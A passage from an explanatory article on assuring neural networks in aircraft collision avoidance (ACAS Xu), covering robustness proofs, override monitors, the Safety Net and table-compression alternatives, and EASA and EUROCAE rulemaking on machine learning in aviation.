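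"Is honest" is even harder to define. A definition would have to cover what is true, what the model represents internally and what a reader will take the model's words to mean, and nobody can write any of these as inequalities about text. A ban on certain phrases would be easy to state, but a model could obey it and still mislead people.

Researchers often prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Katz and colleagues did this for some ACAS Xu inputs. A robustness proof doesn't require a definition of the right answer, so a network can pass even if it gives the same wrong answer to an input and to every slightly changed version of it.

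### Overriding the network

Engineers can also leave the network unproven and write a separate program, a monitor, that overrides it. The monitor might force a turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching, whatever the network advises. It is short enough that developers can trace its code to a requirement, as they do with conventional software. But it protects only against errors that somebody knows how to detect, and the output checks in AlphaFold 3 have the same limit.

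For collision avoidance, the table makes it possible to detect every disagreement. Christensen and colleagues tested a design called a Safety Net on two simplified, open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents:

1. Train a network on the full table.
2. Run it on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a small table.
3. In flight, look in the small table first, and use the network only if the situation isn't there.

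In the best designs, the networks were right for at least 97% of the entries, so the small table only needed to hold the remaining 3% or less. The combined program was almost 1,000 times smaller than the full table for turns and more than 10 times smaller for climbs and descents. It always agrees with the full table at the listed situations, but real measurements usually fall between them, where the check doesn't cover the network's behaviour. Rounding each measurement to the nearest listed situation would close this gap but would lose the smoothness that Julian and colleagues credit for some of their networks' successes. The real systems' tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones tested.

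Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without machine learning. They turned each table into a chart of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the measurements, and merged branches that continue in the same way. This reduced each 944-megabyte table to less than 3 megabytes without changing any advice. On a desktop computer, the charts also ran faster on average than the neural networks. The charts store only the best advice, not the scores that ACAS Xu has to combine when there are several intruders, so they can't yet handle that case. But they show that, for a single intruder, the table can fit on an aircraft without a neural network.

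### Where regulators stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. According to Christensen and colleagues, developers must limit how much worse the model may do on new inputs, check it against its requirements, and show that it behaves stably in all the conditions it is meant for, including rare ones. EASA does not consider tests on a finite set of examples sufficient.

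EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA says a proposed new version of the guidance also covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) still listed this version as proposed in a paper for a September 2026 meeting.

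Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft since 2019. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. That month, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.
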